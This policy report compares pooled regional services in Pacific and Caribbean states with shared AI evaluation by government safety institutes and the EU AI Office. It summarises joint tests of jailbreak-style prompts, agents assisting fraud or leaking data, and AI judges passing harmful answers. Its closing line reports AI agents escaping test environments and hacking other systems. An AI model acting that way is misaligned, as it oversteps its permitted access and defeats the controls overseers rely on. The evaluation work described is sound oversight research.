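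Some members still went against the group. Kiribati issued more fishing days than its allocation and made separate deals with foreign fleets. Tuvalu helped defeat a proposal to extend a ban on floating devices that attract fish, because the ban would have affected its own waters most. But the arrangement has held, and all 17 members of the Forum Fisheries Agency sent a minister or senior official to its meeting in Wellington in mid-2026, according to the agency's *25th Annual Forum Fisheries Committee (FFC) Ministers Meeting Communique* (2026).

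Air Pacific's owners had no such common interest. Seven island governments held shares in the Fiji-based airline in the 1970s and 1980s, and a flight to one capital did little for the others. When the airline cut services to Honiara in 1974 to restore its profits, Solomon Islands complained that it had had no say. Other governments suspected that Fiji was gaining most and were reluctant to invest more. Nauru and Samoa ran airlines of their own, so there were too many seats for the number of passengers. The regional scheme ended in the 1980s, when Air Pacific effectively became a joint venture between Fiji's government and the Australian airline Qantas. The company later prospered.

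The Pacific Forum Line, a shipping company, had similar trouble. Its government directors demanded services on unprofitable routes but wouldn't pay for them. The line stayed in business with money from New Zealand and by dropping those routes, though dropping them lost it political support. Samoa bought it in 2012.

The results of an AI model evaluation are more like fisheries data than like a flight, because one member can use them without leaving less for the others. Members could still disagree over which model to test first, much as they did over flight routes.

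### Why members hold back

Dornan and Newton Cain explain these results partly through club theory, a branch of economics that goes back to a 1965 article by James Buchanan. A club good, such as a members' swimming pool, is excludable, meaning the supplier can keep out people who don't pay. Until it gets crowded, it is also non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for others. Street lighting is non-rival but not excludable, which makes it a public good. A pooled institution resembles a club because its members share the cost and can refuse to serve outsiders.

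Australia's constitution obliges its states to hand certain tasks to the federal government. No such document binds the Pacific's countries, so each one stays in a club only while it gains overall. Its net gain is

*B* − *F* − *A* − *S*,

where *B* is the benefit of the service, *F* the membership fee and *A* the cost of harmonising laws and policies. *S* is what the country loses when its national office closes, which Dornan and Newton Cain call "sovereignty benefits".

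Suppose four small countries and one large one consider a joint service (the figures are invented):

| US$ million a year | Each small country | The large country |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit (*B*) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Fee (*F*) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Adjustment cost (*A*) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lost sovereignty benefits (*S*) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Net gain | +0.5 | −0.2 |

The five countries together would gain US$1.8 million a year, but the large country stays out and the others have to cover its fee. If each small country paid the large one US$0.1 million to join, all five would gain, but a minister from a small island would struggle to defend that payment at home.

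Joint fuel buying failed in a similar way. Larger countries expected little from it, and only five small states signed up. Several countries wanted to host the regional storage hub, and the signatories were unwilling to change their laws and fuel standards for uncertain savings. Work stopped in 2011 or 2012, when the donor money ran out.

Politics makes pooling even less attractive. The benefits can take years to arrive, and voters tend to credit them to the regional agency rather than the minister who gave up control. Ministers also have trouble controlling a shared body's staff, which economists call a principal–agent problem. Pacific agencies answer to donors as well as to their members, and some have competed with those members for aid.

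### What donor money does to a club

The schemes received over 80% of their funding from donors on average, more than in regions such as the Caribbean. The main regional bodies differed widely, though:

| Body | Income (A$ million) | From island members | From donors, including Australia and New Zealand | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Community, 2011 | 89.0 | 2% | 90% | 8% |
| Pacific Islands Forum Secretariat, 2012 | 15.8 | 3% | 90% | 5% |
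| Forum Fisheries Agency, 2009 | 13.4 | 4% | 59% | 37% |
| University of the South Pacific, 2011 | 82.4 | 34% | 21% | 45% |

The audit initiative collected NZ$2,600 in membership fees towards a budget of NZ$3.2 million. When donors pay the fees, membership is weak evidence that a government values the service. In the example above, free membership would bring in the large country, with a gain of US$0.1 million, which would be worthwhile. But if the service were worth only US$0.4 million to each small country, free membership would also lead them to join a scheme that cost more than it was worth. Dornan and Newton Cain (2013) call aid a price distortion for this reason in *Regional service delivery in the Pacific*.

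Even so, their own verdicts don't show that donor money makes failure more likely. Of the schemes they could judge, eight of the 14 with significant donor funding succeeded, as did three of the five without it. This is too few schemes to settle the question, and donors may have chosen the harder tasks.

Relying on members for funding has its own dangers. From 2019 Fiji, the largest contributor to the University of the South Pacific, withheld its grant and demanded an independent investigation into alleged mismanagement by the vice-chancellor, Pal Ahluwalia. The university's council had already cleared him, and staff objected to one member state trying to dictate to the council, according to Asia Pacific Report's *USP staff slam Fiji's freezing of F$28m grant*. Fiji deported Ahluwalia, who then ran the university from Samoa. By September 2022 the withheld money came to F$78 million, almost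 half a year's revenue, according to Times Higher Education's *Troubled waters for cash-starved University of the South Pacific* (2022).

The pressure eased only when Fijians changed their government. The new finance minister, Biman Prasad, promised to restore the yearly grant of about F$34 million (Asia Pacific Report, *Additional budget funds earmarked for USP arrears, says Prasad*, 2023). The arrears had passed F$100 million by early 2023, and Fiji had paid off F$10 million of them by that December (FBC News, *Government takes steps to clear USP grant arrears*, 2023). The university survived, and in November 2026 its council approved Transform Aqorau, head of Solomon Islands' national university, as the next vice-chancellor (Solomon Times, *USP Council endorses Transform Aqorau as next Vice-Chancellor and President*, 2026).

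Dornan and Newton Cain had credited the university's recovery from earlier troubles to strong leadership backed by its members. The row with Fiji fits that explanation, but it also shows how quickly an institution counted as a success can come close to ruin.

### How far to trust the success rate

Eleven successes out of the 19 schemes they could judge is 58%. Reasonable people could count differently:

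- Eight failures is the published total, but it adds up only if the vaccine scheme is one of them. The scheme did supply vaccines to 13 countries and territories, though members often paid late.
- Fuel and medicine buying count as failures because they never started. Yet Dornan, Newton Cain and Howes (2013), in *Pooling in the Pacific*, had argued a few months earlier that dropping an impractical idea is good policymaking. Leaving both out raises the rate to 65%.
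- Two of the successes are doubtful examples of pooling. Tuvalu and Kiribati buy medicines through Fiji's own system, and Australia led the mission to Solomon Islands. Without these two, the rate is 53%.

The revised version also has 11 successes, though not quite the same ones. Dornan and Newton Cain dropped the business lobby group, added a maritime programme that they judged a success, and moved the Micronesian shipping regulator from "yes" to "debated". Nobody knows what shipping in Micronesia would have been like without the regulator, so either verdict is defensible.

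A bigger worry is that the list may be missing forgotten failures. All the unlaunched or partly launched schemes on it date from 2007 or later, although governments had discussed buying fuel together since the earliest days of Pacific regionalism. Older proposals that were abandoned during discussions probably left few records. Four more failures would push the success rate below half.

Donors can also make a weak body look successful, because survival is one of the four tests and aid can keep a body going after its members lose interest. Dornan and Newton Cain did look beyond survival, and called Air Pacific and the shipping line failures while both were still running. The gap in success rates between transport or bulk buying and the other services would remain even if a few verdicts changed, so it is more reliable than the overall rate.

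### Fuel buying returns in 2026

The war between the United States and Iran gave Pacific countries a strong new reason to buy fuel together. Some were already spending up to a quarter of their GDP on fuel, and several held about a month's supply or less, according to ANU Reporter's *The fuel crisis has hit the Pacific hard*.

In April the chair of the Pacific Islands Forum, Jeremiah Manele, announced a regional fuel emergency before most member governments had been consulted, as ACAPMAg's *Pacific leaders declared a fuel emergency but some didn't know about it* (2026) reported. Poor consultation was also part of the reason health ministers rejected the joint medicine scheme in 2009. Leaders agreed on the emergency in May. Manele then suggested a joint purchasing pool, but the Forum's secretary-general, Baron Waqa, thought it too early to discuss one, according to Pasifika TV's *Pacific Islands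 leaders endorse fuel taskforce plan amid concerns about oil supply*. Ministers set up a taskforce instead, and Australia and New Zealand paid for audits of fuel stocks.

In August, Waqa still described cooperation on fuel procurement as something countries could do (FBC News' *Fuel crisis threatens Pacific economies* (2026)). A crisis makes pooling more useful to everyone, but members still have to agree on standards, storage and payment, which is hard to do in a few months.

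Dornan and Newton Cain had predicted that pooling would expand slowly and that looser cooperation would remain the norm. *Affirmed, noted, endorsed* (2026), a Devpolicy Blog post that Newton Cain co-wrote, counts 38 uses of "reaffirmed" and one of "tasked" in the leaders' 2026 communiqué. The leaders also agreed terms for a new renewable energy commissioner, with Australia providing the first A$1.89 million.

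### Should regional bodies only advise?

Before Pacific leaders met in May 2014, Dornan told RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, that regional bodies should advise national bodies and leave them to provide the services. His example was help with contract negotiations, which governments often cannot get at short notice. Sharing advice takes few resources, requires members to give up very little control, and avoids quarrels over whose capital gets the flights.

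The study's own results suggest that regional bodies can succeed at providing services. Only one of the 11 successes, the trade adviser's office, exists mainly to give advice, and problems with donor funding hampered its work. The university teaches, the examinations board runs a school qualification, and the fisheries agency registers and tracks boats, though it also advises governments. Dornan's examples of poor results came from transport, so his evidence is stronger for keeping regional bodies out of commercial services than for keeping them out of all services.

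Advice also requires national staff who can use it, and the Caribbean's medicine reviewers have found that many governments do not act on theirs. Dornan and Newton Cain worry that regional bodies which train national staff undermine the purpose of pooling, which is to make up for skills that members lack. But all four bodies with national training as their main aim were among the successes, so a body can probably train staff and make up for missing skills. In very small states, local auditors may have conflicts of interest that advice and training would not remove, and a regional team can do the audit instead. But the results were mixed when Kiribati, Nauru and Tuvalu tried sharing audits.

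## Who does what when AI safety institutes test models together?

Governments have not yet built a pooled institution for testing AI. The closest arrangement is the international network of AI safety institutes ("the Network"), whose members remain separate government bodies but have tested several models together. In the three joint exercises they have published, two or three institutes led the work and ran most of the tests, while most of the others translated questions and checked answers. Kenya, the only African member, went from checking answers to writing test tasks, but there is no public record of it running a model.

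### Ten members and no binding powers

The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), founded the Network in November 2024, according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. None is a small state under the usual population cutoff, though Singapore, with about six million people, counts as one under looser definitions.

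The members signed a mission statement at the launch in San Francisco, as Jackson reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (2024). They share information and some common advice, the two lightest forms of pooling, but they did not give the Network power to make a member run a test or accept a result.

In December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a release from the British technology department (DSIT).

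On 12 February 2026, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026), the members published what they had agreed in San Diego. The full statement, in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, has eight points of agreement. Evaluators should set an objective before testing, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and choose settings that suit the purpose. They should also check results for faults, report each evaluation separately, put the main findings in plain language, estimate uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures.

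Five questions remained open:

- Should an evaluation start from a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm?
- What should evaluators test first when money and staff are short?
- Which methods and results should they keep secret because publication could help attackers?
- How much should report templates vary?
- How should evaluators test a whole AI system, as opposed to the model inside it?

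The agreed points are mostly good scientific practice, which members have little reason to oppose. The question of what to test first is still open and is more political. Members of the Network don't have to settle it because each decides for itself, but a pooled institution with one budget would have to.

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests that software grades, often with another AI model as the judge. It does not cover interpreting results, trying to break a model's safeguards, or testing AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced that the members would turn to agents next. Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper on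 one of February's open questions. The Canadian paper, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, lists the EU as a fourth contributor to the series.

### What the three exercises tested

These exercises are useful as a record of how several governments run one evaluation together. The models they tested are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

| | Pilot | Languages and cybersecurity | Agents |
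|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Leads | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | Singapore (data leaks and fraud), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) |
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four, all unnamed |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, a multilingual knowledge test | About 700 prompts on five kinds of harm, and two hacking benchmarks | 156 tasks on leaks and fraud, and 119 hacking tasks |
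| Scoring of harmful behaviour | Not tested | One AI judge, checked by people | Two AI judges, checked by people |

In the pilot, the three lead institutes gave the same mathematics test to the same model and got different scores. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* puts Singapore's first score at 89.9% and the American score at 96.4%. The teams met weekly, shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that their software extracted the final answer in different ways and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

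The scores on the reading test also differed, this time because the teams chose different instructions for the model. The US team spent extra time writing detailed instructions to help the model perform well, and got a score of 82.7. Singapore and Britain used basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. Whoever decides how much effort goes into the instructions can therefore change a model's score by more than nine points, even when everyone has agreed on the test.

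For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human annotators judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. The AI judge disagreed with the annotators about more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). Often the model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the AI judge had rated the answer acceptable because of the warning.

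Local knowledge changed some of the results. Canada's annotators pointed out that one copyright prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. An answer that broke the law in another country was therefore harmless in Canada, and a central team could easily have missed this.

The third exercise gave agents simulated tools and tasks such as handling private files or helping with a fraud. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that one model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%. The two AI judges disagreed with people far more often than the judge in the second exercise had. One disagreed in 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. One task asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and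 the judges classed the request as harmless. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. According to its developer, the weaker judge supported only English.

In the cybersecurity part, three institutes gave two open models hacking puzzles and varied one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference. Ten attempts at each puzzle gave hardly more certainty than five, and the models gained little from working beyond one million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), although the limit was 2.5 million. Using five attempts and a one-million-token limit would cut the most an institute could spend on computing by four-fifths. These savings may not carry over to newer models, which can work productively for much longer, but the results suggest that a small institute should test its settings before paying for a large run.

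### Who ran the models?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the reports on all three exercises to record what each institute did. Ten members took part in each of the first two exercises and nine in the third, making 29 records. The pilot report names only its three leads, so seven records are blank.

| Institute | Pilot | Languages and cybersecurity | Agents |
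|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Commented on analysis | Absent |
| Japan | Not documented | Co-led, ran models | Translated, annotated |
| Australia | Not documented | Ran models | Ran models, proposed measures |
| France | Not documented | Supplied a benchmark, annotated | Ran models, added tasks |
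| South Korea | Not documented | Translated, annotated | Ran models, varied settings |
| EU AI Office | Not documented | Commented on analysis | Ran models |
| Canada | Not documented | Translated, annotated | Translated, annotated |
| Kenya | Not documented | Annotated | Wrote tasks, translated, annotated |

Institutes that led also ran models in all eight cases, while those that did not lead ran models in only five of 14. In the language tests, for example, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on its own software, wrote the guide for annotators, built the calculator for the results and led the analysis. The other institutes received the model's answers and judged them.

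In the second exercise, Kenya annotated answers in Kiswahili and wrote the section on that language. In the third, it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and helped analyse the hacking tests. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with its own instruments. Canada has no recorded model runs either, so national wealth cannot fully explain which institutes run the models.

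Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of control that people often treat as one. Design authority is control over what an evaluation tests, how evaluators score it and how they interpret the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. They further divide design authority into framework authority, which is the power to set the rules, such as what counts as harm, and content authority, which is the power to add tasks or languages under rules someone else has set. Kenya gained content authority in the third exercise but not framework authority.

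### Four configurations of control

The study also examined 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, including Kenya's part in the second and third exercises. It sorts all of these arrangements into four configurations:

| Configuration | Who holds design authority | Who holds infrastructure authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, or partly the evaluator | Others | Kenya in the joint exercises |
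| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or nobody because no models were run | AfroBench, a test of 64 African languages that ran on companies' computing credits |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part, but with little money | Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group that studied speech recognition |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office in the third exercise |

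Each arrangement needs a different remedy. More computing power would help Sunbird, which already chooses its own questions, but it would do less for an institute that has to use another institute's definition of harm. AfroBench needs access to models that a company cannot withdraw.

Some of the African projects that controlled their own infrastructure did so cheaply. Sunbird's study took about 20 hours on high-end chips, paid for by a foundation grant. A South African team measured sentiment in tweets with university computers and paid cloud services, and had no outside funding. Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans to a Barcelona project but had no part in the design or analysis. The project needed only one ordinary graphics card, so the hospitals were kept out by a lack of specialists and of authority to run such a study, rather than a lack of hardware. Small states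 often lack the same specialists and authority.

The study compares the African projects with AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. Under AEF-1, evaluators must at least be able to query the model freely, and should preferably be able to inspect its internals. They also need enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and the freedom to decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results. None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documents all of these conditions. Adan and colleagues concede that few academic evaluations anywhere would do so, and that AEF-1 fits some of their cases poorly because its drafters had outside tests of companies' systems in mind.

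AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes rules for evaluators who work inside AI companies. They should not be owned by those companies or do significant other business with them, and their pay should not depend on their findings. These rules guard against pressure from developers, but an institute could follow all of them and still be unable to repeat a test because another government's institute owns the platform.

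### How strong is the evidence?

The study relies on public documents, which may describe the leads' work more fully than anyone else's, so "not documented" doesn't mean that an institute did nothing. The documents also differ on who led the third exercise. Adan and colleagues follow the main report in naming Singapore and Britain, but the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) adds Japan. If that is right, one lead has no recorded model runs in that exercise, and the pattern is a little weaker than it looks.

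The documents also cannot show whether an institute chose its role. Canada may have preferred to contribute its language experts and spend its computing budget elsewhere, and Kenya may also have agreed to specialise. Under the study's definitions, Canada's role would count as "extractive collaboration", which seems a harsh term if a rich government volunteered for the role.

The link between infrastructure and independence is also partly true by definition. Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so an evaluator without infrastructure cannot score highly. They acknowledge this but argue that the cases are still informative, because design authority alone never gave an evaluator more than partial independence. The study covers 12 projects, two of which were also joint exercises, so the pattern is only tentative evidence and worth checking elsewhere.

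The evidence is mixed on whether automated scoring was worst for the languages of countries with the least control. Kiswahili fits that pattern in the third exercise, and no Indian institute took part to represent Telugu or Hindi. But in the second exercise the worst language was Japanese, even though Japan co-led the work and ran its own tests, and Kiswahili was not among the six languages with more than 5% disagreement. A shortage of training data probably explains much of the trouble with Telugu and Kiswahili. Still, a member with a say over the scoring could have insisted on testing the automated judges in its own language first.

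### Direct access or specialisation?

Adan and colleagues want every participant in a joint exercise to receive model access and computing power directly, and to lead at least one part of the work, including its scoring. They also want participants to have written terms that last several years and the right to publish separately and keep using the shared tools.

There is a good case for letting a few institutes run all the tests. The second exercise used common instructions for its hacking tests from the start, and International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time the pilot had spent reconciling results. If ten institutes each used their own software, they would have far more to reconcile. An institute with only a few staff may also contribute more by finding errors in Kiswahili answers,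 which nobody in Singapore could do as well, than by learning to operate a computing cluster.

But the pilot also shows the risk of relying on one institute. Singapore's first mathematics score, 89.9%, was more than six points too low, and the teams noticed only because two others had run the same test. If Singapore had worked alone, the other members would probably have accepted its score.

Checking doesn't require everyone to repeat everything. Suppose a fault spoils a share *p* of the answers, and a member reruns *m* randomly chosen tasks with its own software. The chance that its sample includes at least one spoiled answer is

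1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

If *p* is 6%, roughly the size of Singapore's error, a sample of 50 tasks has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected task. The member still has to recognise the fault, which is harder when a model's answers vary between runs. It also needs its own scoring code, because the lead's code would repeat the lead's mistake.

Institutes can save a lot of money by sharing the work. If a full run costs US$100,000 (an invented figure), ten institutes that each did one would spend US$1 million between them. If one did the full run and the other nine each repeated a tenth of it, the total would be US$190,000.

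Singapore and South Korea tried something in between. They tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office tasks, and Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reported the results in January. According to a later paper, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the two institutes used the same scenarios but ran separate tests with their own methods. In one scenario, two models completed every task correctly but never handled the data safely. Each partner kept control of its own testing, though both could already afford to run models.

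Some of what Adan and colleagues ask for already exists. Singapore put the second exercise's prompts and measures into its free testing software, and anyone can download both models. Kenya could therefore probably have repeated that exercise without anyone's permission if it had the computing power and staff. The third exercise is harder to repeat because the report does not name its models, and one model's developer keeps the files private. Direct access would help considerably with tests like that.

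### Has the Network weakened?

Days after the Network's launch, Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, asked whether uncertainty over the US institute's future and Britain's apparent reluctance to make developers submit models for testing would hold the Network back. The American role did shrink quickly. The United States led the pilot, only commented on the second exercise and was absent from the third.

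The United States nevertheless stayed in the Network. The third exercise used hacking tests that CAISI had adapted, CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and UK AISI still listed the United States as a member in July 2026. The stated US reasons for taking part now focus more openly on national interests. NIST wants CAISI's work in the Network to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and it wants CAISI to speak up for US interests there. These aims might make other members warier of American proposals, but they also give Washington a reason to stay.

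The number of institutes running models grew from three in the pilot to four in the second exercise and six in the third, while the United States stepped back. More worryingly, the joint exercises then seem to have stopped. Adan and colleagues searched until October 2026 and found none published after July 2025. Singapore and South Korea's work involved only those two members.

The Network has since focused on written guidance, which takes fewer resources to produce and is easier to agree on. Guidance can help a new institute a great deal, but it doesn't provide a model to test or anyone to check the institute's results. Guidance has also been slow to arrive. The members tested agents together in mid-2025, but their first guidance document, a year later, still didn't cover agents.

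That document builds mainly on a NIST draft, so the Network still depends on American expertise. In November 2026, NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* reported that the US testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports. If this continues, the other members will have to write more of the guidance themselves.

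## What shared AI oversight have small states and regions set up or proposed?

None of the Network's ten members is a small state under the usual cutoff. Small states outside the Network have so far produced proposals. A Caribbean task force spent a year on common AI policies and suggested a shared oversight body, but governments have not given it a home, a budget or powers. The European Union already has a common regulator that can inspect advanced AI models and fine their developers, and the EU's smallest members can call on shared experts.

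### A year of work in the Caribbean

The Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU), CARICOM's lead agency for information technology, launched the Caribbean AI Task Force in July 2025, according to Jamaica Observer's *CTU launches Caribbean AI task force* (2025). The region's technology ministers backed it with a resolution that October and gave it one year to recommend common policies.

The chair, Craig Ramlal, is an engineer at the University of the West Indies. Ramlal (2026) counts 36 members in *Final report on AI harmonization*. Seven countries nominated people, and others came from regional agencies, universities and companies, including IBM. The members served in their own capacity, so their conclusions are expert advice that no government has to follow.

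The Caribbean AI Task Force's *Interim Report* (2025) came out in December, and the CTU presented it as a basis for consultation. The *Final Report* (2026) followed in July at a forum in Trinidad, which the CTU described in *Caribbean Charts a United Course for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The final report describes four gaps:

- Representation: Caribbean states are largely absent from the forums that write AI rules and technical standards. The rules still reach them through trade agreements and companies' terms of service.
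- Coordination: CARICOM has no common AI instrument, so each government deals with the largest technology companies alone.
- Implementation: governments make commitments without costing them, naming a responsible body or planning how to check progress.
- Research: universities and a few firms work on AI, but little of this work becomes a product that the region owns.

There is good evidence for the implementation gap. In early 2026 no CARICOM member had a national AI strategy in force. For 11 of the 15 members, the Task Force's table shows neither a strategy in preparation nor a readiness assessment by UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency. Suriname is one of the 11, though the Task Force elsewhere counts it among states that have begun or finished an assessment. Privacy law is also uneven. Eleven members have passed data protection laws, but Saint Vincent's dates from 2003 and has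 never come into force, and Trinidad and Tobago has no working regulator. A shared body that examined how a hospital's AI system handled patient records would face different rules in each country.

The Task Force somewhat overstates the coordination gap. It calls CARICOM the only bloc of comparable standing without a binding collective AI instrument, but only two of the ten instruments it lists for other groups, the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty, are binding. The African Union has a strategy, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has a voluntary guide. CARICOM could catch up with most of these groups by publishing a guide, but that would not give anyone the power to inspect an AI model.

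### What would the Caribbean body do?

The proposal became vaguer between the two reports:

| | Interim report, December 2025 | Final report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | An AI Oversight Network or coordinating body | An existing regional body, designated or strengthened, "rather than necessarily creating a new one" |
| Tasks | Set certification standards, keep a registry of approved AI systems, share knowledge | Oversee and coordinate, pool regulatory staff, carry out joint risk assessments |
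| Enforcement | Possibly a shared compliance and enforcement unit to help smaller states | Not specified |
| Possible hosts | CROSQ, CARICOM's standards organisation | The CTU, the Caribbean Development Bank or IMPACS, CARICOM's crime and security agency |
| Computing power | A regional centre for training, evaluation and audit, among other uses | A study of shared, distributed facilities |
| Cost and timetable | An action plan to follow | None |

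The Task Force prefers an existing body because policies last longest in institutions that outlive governments. This is sensible, and a host that already has staff and a legal identity could also start sooner. But none of the four candidates was set up to test AI models, and the choice of host would affect what the new body works on. CROSQ would probably concentrate on certifying products, and IMPACS on cyberattacks and faked videos. The development bank raised the loan that endowed the Caribbean Court of Justice, so it has useful funding experience, but it also lends to the governments whose AI projects the new body might have to criticise.

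Neither report settles whether the body could make a company hand over information or make a member accept its findings. A registry of approved systems would matter only if governments agreed to buy from it, much as OECS members agree to buy contracted medicines through their joint service. The Task Force suggests using government contracts as leverage by requiring suppliers to commit to basic transparency and audits. A supplier could easily ignore this requirement if it came only from Dominica, which has about 70,000 people, but less easily if it were in 15 countries' contracts.

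The Task Force's clearest testing proposal is to check, before a government uses an AI system, whether it works equally well across Caribbean languages, dialects and population groups. It doesn't say which body should do this. It also says the region doesn't need to compete in developing the most advanced models, so the shared body would probably test products that governments want to buy and leave it to others to test new models for dangerous abilities.

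The Caribbean AI Task Force deliberately left a budget and costed plan out of its final report because it considered those decisions to belong to the institutions that would carry them out. This is reasonable, since a panel of volunteers cannot commit government money. But the Task Force had promised an action plan with timelines and responsibilities, and it blames the region's implementation gap partly on missing costs and unclear ownership. At the launch, the CTU's deputy secretary-general, Nigel Cassimire, asked for commitments that were "time-bound, fundable and measurable" (The UWI, 2026), but the plan for a shared oversight body does not yet meet any of these conditions.

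Paying for shared oversight will be difficult because many Caribbean states are too rich to qualify for the cheapest development loans. The Task Force recommends partnerships with companies, supported by development banks, for government AI projects. This would be a poor way to fund oversight, since a company that helped pay for a system would have a stake in its test results.

### Has any government adopted the plan?

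No CARICOM government appears to have adopted the recommendations. Ramlal reports that the region's technology ministers "recognised" the Task Force's work as important for forming common policies, which commits them to little. In June 2026, a month before the final report, CARICOM (2026) announced that these ministers had agreed on "frameworks" for AI and other digital subjects, but it did not name or describe the AI framework. The UWI reports that delegates at the July forum were only beginning to discuss how to carry out the recommendations.

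International organisations may have moved faster. The Caribbean AI Task Force says its interim report helped shape a 2026–2030 AI programme run by CARICOM and the UN Development Programme.

CARICOM has made a firmer commitment on cybersecurity. In November 2026, its security ministers endorsed an updated action plan and ordered IMPACS to coordinate it (CARICOM, 2026). A steering committee had already met. The comparison is a little unfair because the cybersecurity plan revises an older one, but the ministers' order shows that they can give a regional agency a clear task when they agree on one.

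### What can the EU's regulator do?

Malta has fewer than 600,000 people and Estonia about 1.4 million, so both are small states under the usual cutoff. Under the EU's AI Act they share a regulator with 25 other countries. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and underlie most chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to use these powers:

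1. It can demand documents and other information from a model's developer.
2. If the information is insufficient, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code.
3. It can require the developer to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
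4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Above €500 million in turnover, the percentage is the higher limit. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. It would also risk losing access to a market of about 450 million people, a threat that Malta could not make alone.

The EU budget pays for the Commission's work on these models, so Malta and Estonia do not have to build their own testing laboratories. One weakness is that the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade agreements and promotes European industry. The office has less formal separation from politics than a central bank or a court, and a large member state or a foreign government could use trade or industrial policy to try to influence a case.

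### What Malta and Estonia gain, and what they still have to do

The AI Act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts. Its members help the AI Office develop tests and can alert it when they suspect a model poses a risk across the EU. National authorities can call on the same experts, though they may have to pay a fee. The Act also provides for testing support structures, which give national authorities independent technical advice. Estonia can therefore pay a specialist for a difficult case instead of competing with technology companies to employ one all year.

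Each EU country has one representative on the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises the Commission and coordinates national authorities. Malta's seat is formally equal to Germany's, although Germany can give its representative a much larger staff.

The countries still supervise most uses of AI themselves, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Each needs at least one authority to police the market and one to approve and monitor the organisations that certify high-risk systems. These authorities must have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, safety and fundamental rights. If an investigation stalls because a developer will not explain the model behind a product, the national authority can ask the AI Office to get the information. Officials in a small state such as Malta still have to recognise that the model is the problem and know what to ask for.

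This division of work suits small members fairly well. Testing a general-purpose model is expensive and gives much the same result for every member, so the centre does it. Checking how a Maltese employer uses the model requires someone who knows Maltese workplaces. A national office may still have too few people to use the help available, a risk also seen in the Caribbean's medicine reviews.

### The first large cases

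Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

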